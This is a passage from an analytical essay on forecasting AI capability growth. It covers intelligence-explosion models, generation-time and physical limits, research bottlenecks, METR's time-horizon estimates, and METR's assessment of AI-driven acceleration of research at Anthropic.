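and A becomes infinite in finite time only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A ln A it is not, although growth is still faster than exponential. Starting from 2.7, the level is 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two, 500 million after three and 5 × 10^23 after four. Ruling out infinity therefore does little to rule out enormous values.

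Economists derive r from a model of research in which

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−φ)

L is the number of researchers, δ is their productivity, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed, better software allows more automated researchers to run, so L grows in proportion to A. Then r = 1 + λ − φ, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than φ, which means the ratio λ/φ, called the returns to research effort, is above 1.

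### The time that each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain sped up the next one immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time."

If no round can take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by then, whatever f is. A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. In an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, computers do the research that doubles their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years.

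A minimum generation time still permits very fast growth. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. After successive rounds, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10^13. If each round takes a month, A passes Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude within six months.

To get a ceiling on the growth rate, a forecaster also has to limit how much one round can achieve. If a round multiplies A by at most m and takes at least τ years, then

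highest possible g = ln(m)/τ

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that large training runs can take three months or more. If every round takes three months, eight rounds fit into two years. If each round multiplies capability by at most 3.16, the total gain can't exceed a factor of 10,000, which is the ceiling in the worked example. If rounds could take half as long, or if each could bring a tenfold gain, the ceiling would be a factor of 100 million.

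The three-month minimum is a judgement based on the length of current training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and that more efficient training would take less time. Ord lists feedback loops that take from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new generation of chip-making machines. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

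*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes one path as particularly plausible. Growth would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI shortened the rounds. It would settle at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

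Measurements can't easily show which path AI is on, because whether A reaches infinity depends on the function f at every level, including levels no system has reached. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is accelerating, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. The same applies to the faster growth in AI time horizons that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in 2026. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, adds that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

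### When infinity is harmless

Some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. One of Ord's examples is the average time between failures. If a system goes from failing once in 100 tasks to never failing, this average rises from about 100 tasks to infinity, although the success rate rises only from 99% to 100%.

The time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes with a stated success rate, behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean the system could perfectly complete tasks of any length, provided they were the kinds of tasks in the test. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems could do harder tasks with less computing. A forecast that assigns some probability to an infinite time horizon is therefore not absurd, and it doesn't imply unlimited intelligence.

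The choice of scale also affects how fat the tail is. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. In the worked example, a ceiling at 10,000 lowers the mean level from infinity to 100, but the mean of the logarithm only from 2 to 1.9. A forecaster who cares about the logarithm can almost ignore the ceiling. The appropriate scale depends on whether the benefit or harm grows with the level or with its logarithm, and for most measures of AI nobody knows which it is.

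### Using power and bandwidth to rule out infinity

Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use physical limits rather than generation times. They also find that capability becomes infinite if its growth is at least proportional to a power of capability greater than 1. They then set an upper limit on that growth:

dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × s

The factor s depends on how fast the hardware can process information. It is capped by the power supply, together with Landauer's limit, and by memory and data-connection bandwidth. Φ(A) describes how much more a system improves from the same amount of processing as its capability, A, increases. If s stays finite and Φ(A) grows no faster than A, capability can't become infinite in finite time.

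This conclusion depends heavily on Φ, which the laws of physics don't determine. If Φ(A) = A² and progress runs at the limit, capability starting from 1 becomes infinite after 1/s years, even with a constant power supply. Halving s only doubles the wait. Ord's argument is stronger in this respect, because a minimum generation time rules out infinite capability in finite time for any choice of Φ. Neither argument gives a useful ceiling on finite growth. For example, Landauer's limit would allow chips to do about 3 million times as many calculations with today's power supply.

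Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose measuring capability by how close a system's errors on a set of tests are to the lowest achievable level. If they have set that level correctly, the scale has a maximum, so no growth equation could make capability on it infinite. A forecaster who wants to use their result needs a measure without a maximum.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject and not from who studies it.

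The usual reply is that progress can still accelerate if the number of automated researchers grows fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the returns to research effort in three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, including one that runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

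Chan and colleagues use the average values, with λ at 1.40 and φ at 1.01, to calculate how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research:

1. The growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, each time software quality doubles.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.
3. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.
4. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

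Continuing the same series gives infinitely many doublings in about 19 months. Software would pass Forethought's limit of 12 orders of magnitude about 17 minutes before the end of that period. A limit on the level would therefore hardly affect the acceleration, but a minimum generation time would stop it much earlier. Chan and colleagues don't take the infinity literally. They note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

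The λ of 1.40 also looks high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to φ, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true returns could be higher.

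Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, such as higher Elo ratings in chess. This argument is weaker than the one about research productivity, because the gains look exponential if we measure them by the odds of winning.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

A single slow step can slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. Thorstad thinks that some steps in AI research will probably be hard to speed up, and that even one such step could delay self-improvement.

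In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) allows extra work on automated tasks to make up for some of the shortage of work on other tasks. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, automating 90% of tasks could multiply research output by up to about 370, not just ten. Automating 99% raises the maximum to about 130,000. The remaining tasks still limit output, but the limit rises as AI learns to do more of them.

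In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes on new tasks quickly enough and also gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do. The return on each must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for new tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration continues in 49% of simulations. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so it can't be used to determine whether a shortage of either would prevent the acceleration.

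### Computing power and time for experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so adding researchers may achieve little if they have to share the same machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite conclusions with two models. In one, extra research labour can easily replace computing power. In the other, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more computing power, because useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers already extrapolate from small ones and could get better at it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that there may also be too little computing power to run the automated researchers or to train new models.

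Some work also has to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Trying every possibility at once is not feasible either. For example, an AI model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

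Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a limit on how many can usefully work at the same time and considers how fast that limit might rise:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
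- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing lasting acceleration.

Trammell does not regard this as a fixed physical limit. Better simulators and faster chips would raise it, and copies of an AI system can share code and results much more easily than people can. Researchers have barely studied how high the limit is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem to see when additional agents stop helping.

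### Physical inputs

Thorstad's remaining argument is that energy, materials and factories take time to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reply that people who make this argument rarely calculate how much growth the constraints would allow. They review nine objections to AI-driven economic growth above 30% a year and find none decisive. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

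The reply is fair, but growth of 30% a year corresponds to a g of only 0.26, far below the rate ceiling of 4.6 in the worked example. Physical bottlenecks could easily allow the economy to grow 30% a year and still rule out hundredfold annual growth in anything that requires new factories. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because it doesn't need new factories.

Thorstad argues that claims of sustained explosive growth are extraordinary and deserve very low credence without extraordinary evidence. Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind these claims "implausible" in 2022 but "undersupported" in the published version (Thorstad 2024). *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to this and similar criticism, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but still considers rapid, safety-relevant change credible. Low credence alone does not justify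 a ceiling if the forecaster needs a mean, because even a 1% chance of a much higher ceiling can double the mean.

### Which limits are derived and which are judged

| Limit | What follows from physics or mathematics | What the forecaster has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | The Sun's total output | How much of it people could use for computing, and how soon |
| Calculations per joule | Landauer's limit on erasing information | Bits erased per calculation, and whether reversible computing is practical |
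| Software efficiency | No numerical limit | Nearly all of the 9 to 15 orders of magnitude |
| Generation time | A minimum time per round rules out infinity | The shortest possible round and the largest gain per round |
| Power and bandwidth | The maximum rate of processing | How much capability each unit of processing adds |
| Research bottlenecks | Whether growth accelerates for given returns and degrees of substitution | The actual values, and whether they will stay the same |

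None of the derived limits gives a ceiling anywhere near 10,000 for a forecast two years ahead. A forecaster who sets a ceiling near that level is relying on a judgement about the fastest possible growth, and should allow for that judgement being wrong. The fastest growth on record could inform the judgement, but a record is a poor guide to what has never been tried, as with wind and solar power.

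Suppose the forecaster thinks that the true rate ceiling is 4.6 a year or higher, and that the excess over 4.6 follows an exponential distribution with mean m. After two years, the chance that the ceiling on the level exceeds x is then

P(H > x) = (x/10,000)^(−1/(2m)), for x above 10,000

This is the uncertain ceiling from the earlier example, with β = 1/(2m). If growth stops at the ceiling and m is 0.5, the mean level is 399. If m is 1 or more, the mean is infinite again. For a forecast five years ahead, the mean is infinite once m reaches 0.25. To get a finite five-year mean from this kind of belief, the forecaster would need to know the highest possible growth rate to within about 0.25 a year on average, and none of the studies above is nearly that precise.

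## How AI forecasters treat extreme values

Known physical limits are too distant to help with a forecast of AI capability two years ahead, so forecasters rely mainly on measured trends. The best-known trend is the growth in AI time horizons, which the nonprofit METR has tracked since 2025. Until late 2026, METR had no tasks that would take a human longer than 30 hours, and by early 2026 the best models could already do many of its longest ones. Forecasters therefore had to judge how far the true time horizons might lie above the range the tasks could measure.

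### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The number describes how hard the tasks are. The AI itself usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

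1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time t:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

4. It then repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

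Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To locate h, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h. If a model still does well on the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the crossing point depends on the curve's assumed shape. In some resamples, most of the long tasks that the model failed are missing by chance, and h comes out very high. The lower end of the interval doesn't have this problem because short tasks are plentiful.

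### The case of Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said at the time that it did not think the top of the interval reflected the model's real ability. It had too few long tasks to set a confident upper bound, but based on using the model and seeing its results on individual tasks and other benchmarks, it would have been surprised by a horizon above 20 hours.

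A rough calculation shows that the long tasks could do little to distinguish METR's estimate from a much longer horizon. METR put the model's 80% time horizon at 27 minutes, which together with the 50% figure implies a β of about 0.58. The model should then succeed at about 33% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 54% if β were the same but the true horizon were 20 hours 25 minutes. METR had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of them took about 16 hours, the model would succeed at about five in the first case and seven or eight in the second.

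A month later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose slightly to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the top of the interval fell to about 12 hours. That drop suggests METR was right to doubt the earlier upper bound, but the test was not independent because the two sets share most of their tasks. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

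METR handled the extreme value well. It published the whole interval and explained separately why it gave the top little weight. Cutting the interval at a figure it found believable would have hidden how little METR could learn from the tasks. It also had a big advantage over most people who set ceilings, because the model already existed and METR could try it out, which nobody can do yet with a model from 2028.

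### Results at the edge of the scale

Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than twice the length of the longest task. A METR analysis from March 2026 tried other reasonable ways to calculate the same figure:

| Change to the method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
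| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the best-known alternative curves | As low as about 8 hours |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, very uncertain |

The second row is surprising because better results on easy tasks lower the estimate. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at very short tasks, and the curve has to slope gently to fit those failures, which pushes the 50% point further out. The last row reflects a selection effect. About a fifth of METR's estimated task lengths are probably wrong by more than a factor of four, and the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated.

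Other evidence supported higher forecasts. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered this much too low. According to the essay, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. AI agents had also written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months.

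Cotra had not set a ceiling, but a narrow forecast can have nearly the same effect. If the forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, those two percentiles would imply about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Cotra had mostly extended the long-run trend, with a small allowance for a faster one. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to almost 70 hours by the end of the year.

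In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". A reader who saw the points on the graph bunch up near 16 hours could easily mistake this limit on what the tasks can measure for a limit on what AI can do.

### A steady rate and an uncertain level

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, or a g of 2.3. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

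The growth rate is much better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling time and the horizons while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction when all the human times were wrong by the same proportion. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, in which case the long tasks are harder than their times suggest and the true doubling time could differ.

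In a forecast several years ahead, an error in the doubling time eventually matters more than an error in today's horizon. Getting today's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by about four months. A doubling time that is 10% too short makes the forecast 1.5 times too high after two years and almost three times too high after five.

There is also some doubt about what a doubling of the time horizon means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside this flat region, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is reassuring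 for METR's trend. But nobody can tell from these tasks whether there is another flat or steep region for longer ones.

### The S-curve that levelled off too soon

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in time horizons might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve directly to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that its inflection point, where growth is fastest, had passed on 6 June 2025.

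Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for language models' basic abilities and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches them to work through a problem before answering. The first curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined model stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then levels off.

The simple S-curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise this error, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Because the error is measured in minutes, a few recent models dominate the result, and the years when horizons were a few seconds or minutes hardly count. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers to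 the exponential's two. The researchers acknowledge these problems and also note that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of a little over an hour and a half on METR's original tasks, so the simple curve implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, already had an estimate above that ceiling when the paper appeared, though its interval extended below it. The interval for Opus 4.6 lies entirely above the ceiling, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours.

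The old exponential trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes would have put Opus 4.6 at about 7 hours, but it reached 12. The November update found that growth was still exponential four months after the two-part model should have diverged from METR's trend, so the plateau has not appeared on the tasks METR measures.

Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and they were right that the data could not exclude a plateau. METR warns in the answers on its results page that small changes in early data can give S-curves very different ceilings. The early data on solar power were also too weak to fix a ceiling reliably.

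Ge and colleagues usefully prove that a product of several S-curves can grow roughly exponentially for a long time, because a new component takes over as an old one flattens. Growth stops after the last component flattens, so the forecast depends on how many components there are. Their model has two, so it levels off unless somebody finds a third. This is premise 3 of the no-mechanism argument, applied to AI progress. The same kind of model built in 2023 would have left out reasoning models.

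A better-supported reason to expect slower growth is that spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, cannot keep rising faster than total computing budgets. Developers could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small part of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January update, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of those budgets. Growth had not obviously slowed by November 2026, but the forecast extends through 2027.

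### Lindy's law as a default

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the S-curve paper first in a list of trends that people had wrongly expected to flatten. Alexander doesn't dispute that exponential growth must end. But anyone who says that AI will stop short of some level should either model the causes of progress or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. Dating the current era of AI to 2019, Alexander gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. This comes from the earlier formula with T = 7 and t = 2:

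1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 2/9

The formula follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The trend will last at least another t years if the share of its life that has already passed is less than T/(T + t). At a random moment, the probability of this is also T/(T + t).

People write about AI progress because it has been fast or has just seemed to falter, so they may be examining the trend at an unusual point rather than a random one. They also choose the trend's start date. METR's January data give a doubling time of about 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so the recent, faster trend may be quite young.

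| When the trend began | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, an early date that Alexander mentions | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, the date Alexander uses | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023 | 3 years | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

None of these figures makes an imminent end the most likely outcome, so Alexander's main point holds. But the law is a weak default, because changing the start date can nearly triple the answer.

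Lindy's law also doesn't specify how the trend ends. Alexander applies it to the time before a trend "changes shape", which could mean that growth speeds up. If we assume instead that growth continues at tenfold a year until it stops, the two-year forecast has a 78% chance of exactly 100-fold growth, no chance of more, and a mean of about 82-fold. Applying Lindy's law this way imposes a ceiling of 100-fold without any argument for one.

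Without a deadline the result is the reverse. The chance that the horizon eventually grows more than x-fold is

P(growth > x) = 7/(7 + log₁₀ x)

Applied to time horizons, Lindy's law gives a tail fatter than any power law. It implies a 37% chance that time horizons grow a trillionfold, because that would take only 12 more years of the trend. The expected time horizon is infinite, and so is the trend's expected remaining life, so Alexander's statement that a trend lasts on average about as long again can only be true of the median. Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone who expects a trend to end now, but a forecaster can't use it to decide how much probability to put on extreme values.

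### The same past with different futures

Even a perfectly smooth record would leave the extremes open. Suppose the time horizon has doubled three times in the past year. The doublings might have taken 4 months each. They might also have taken 4.4, 4 and 3.6 months, each 10% shorter than the one before, or 3.6, 4 and 4.4 months, each about 10% longer. The three paths start and finish the year together, and in between, the first is never more than about 7% away from either of the others. METR's intervals usually span at least a factor of two in each direction, so no measurement could tell these paths apart. If each pattern continues, the results are very different:

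| Growth after | Each doubling 10% longer | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5-fold | 8-fold | 21-fold |
| 2 years | 19-fold | 64-fold | 7,200-fold |
| 3 years | 57-fold | 512-fold | Infinite |

On the last path the horizon becomes infinite after 32 months. As noted earlier, that is less absurd than it sounds.

The AI Futures Model, a widely used forecast of when AI will automate AI research, has a setting called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the one before. One of the original METR paper's main authors discusses this setting in a METR note on the limits of the time-horizon measure. The author sees a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since a fully general AI should be able to handle tasks of any length. But there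 is little data on how much faster, and changing this setting alone moves the model's date for the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050.

One setting alone produces a range of 22 years, which leaves the extremes very uncertain. The record of time horizons can't narrow that range much, so the forecaster has to choose the setting by judgement. The choice affects the far tail most, as with β in the earlier example of an uncertain ceiling. According to the same note, readers should be careful about inferring much from horizons of months or years, because all of METR's tasks were self-contained, while most projects of that length involve working with other people.

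### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the path with ever-shorter doublings becomes more plausible. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI had sped up research there. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR took no payment for the work.

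METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

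When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR could not say which explanation was right.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

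Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement than on the published numbers. METR's openness about the redactions makes its judgement easier to rely on, but its statement that it saw no bottleneck is hard to weigh without knowing where it looked.

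The uncertainty already affects a decision, because the range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well to either side of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy calls this threshold "dramatically accelerated progress", roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

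### From twice as fast to superintelligence

Cotra drew a much more dramatic conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace means AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than two. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. Capability depends on computing power and on better software. If computing grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration. If it used to account for half of progress, it must now improve three times as fast. If it accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
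2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing. If the two matter equally and the computing is fixed, research work has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three, which gives four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten.
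4. If better models keep making researchers faster, the acceleration compounds. The "naive extrapolation" then reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. The table applies the first two steps to other figures from METR's assessment, assuming that software previously accounted for half of progress.

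| Overall pace compared with before | Software must improve | Research work must increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6-fold |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2-fold |
| 2 times | 3 times as fast | 9-fold |
| 3 times | 5 times as fast | 25-fold |

A range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace becomes a range of about 3 to 25 for research work. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, its own contribution is somewhat smaller. A wide range of self-reports would have matched some row of the table, so the agreement with the staff's estimate is weaker support than it seems.

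The fourth step is the most doubtful. The third step shows that researchers must become steadily faster just to maintain a doubled pace. For progress to keep accelerating, the returns to research effort must stay above the threshold of 1, and some published intervals extend below it. METR measured a change of pace over one year, which could equally be a one-time shift to a faster exponential.

The evidence also comes mostly from work whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In METR's November update, staff scored new evaluations designed by AI models and judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study requires the same sort of judgement, this weakness could hold back AI research even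 as programming becomes almost effortless.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the extrapolation more convincing. He also considers it possible that AI systems will be improving themselves without human help in less than a year, but lists ways the extrapolation could fail, such as mistaken estimates or bottlenecks that nobody has hit yet. A year seems too early to be a forecaster's median, but plausible enough that it shouldn't be excluded. Cotra's argument requires returns to research that are high but within the published estimates, and it does not violate any known limit.

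### What "no bottleneck observed" can support

The absence of a visible bottleneck is sometimes taken as a reason to expect that growth will continue to accelerate. It is a modest reason at best, because a severe bottleneck can be almost invisible while the pace has only doubled. Suppose some share of research, such as waiting for long training runs, can't go any faster, and AI speeds up everything else:

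| Share of research that can't speed up | Speed-up of the rest needed to double the pace | Fastest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | No limit |
| 1% | 2.02 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 2.25 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 4 times |

METR would have to measure the researchers' speed-up to within about 10% to tell a share of 10% from none, and to within about 1% to detect a share of 1%. Its published estimates are far less precise than that. A distant ceiling on a fat tail poses the same problem. A limit of ten times the old pace has hardly any effect on data from a period when the pace was twice the old one.

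METR could have seen some bottlenecks before they took effect. If staff had been running short of computing power for experiments, or if each improvement had begun to need much more work than the last, interviews and internal data should have shown it. METR's finding is therefore good evidence against a limit just above the current pace. It is weaker evidence against a limit at a pace five or ten times faster, because progress could then be held up by steps that nobody at Anthropic has had to wait for yet.

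Someone who takes METR's finding as a guarantee of further acceleration is using the no-mechanism argument in reverse, ruling out a slowdown because no known mechanism would cause one. Both versions of the argument depend on having a complete list of mechanisms.

At the November rate, time horizons grow 100-fold in two years. At 1.3 times that pace they would grow 400-fold, at twice the pace 10,000-fold, and at three times the pace a millionfold. A forecaster who sets a two-year ceiling at 10,000-fold is therefore assuming that the pace can at most double again, and METR's range for the acceleration gives no reason to be sure of that.
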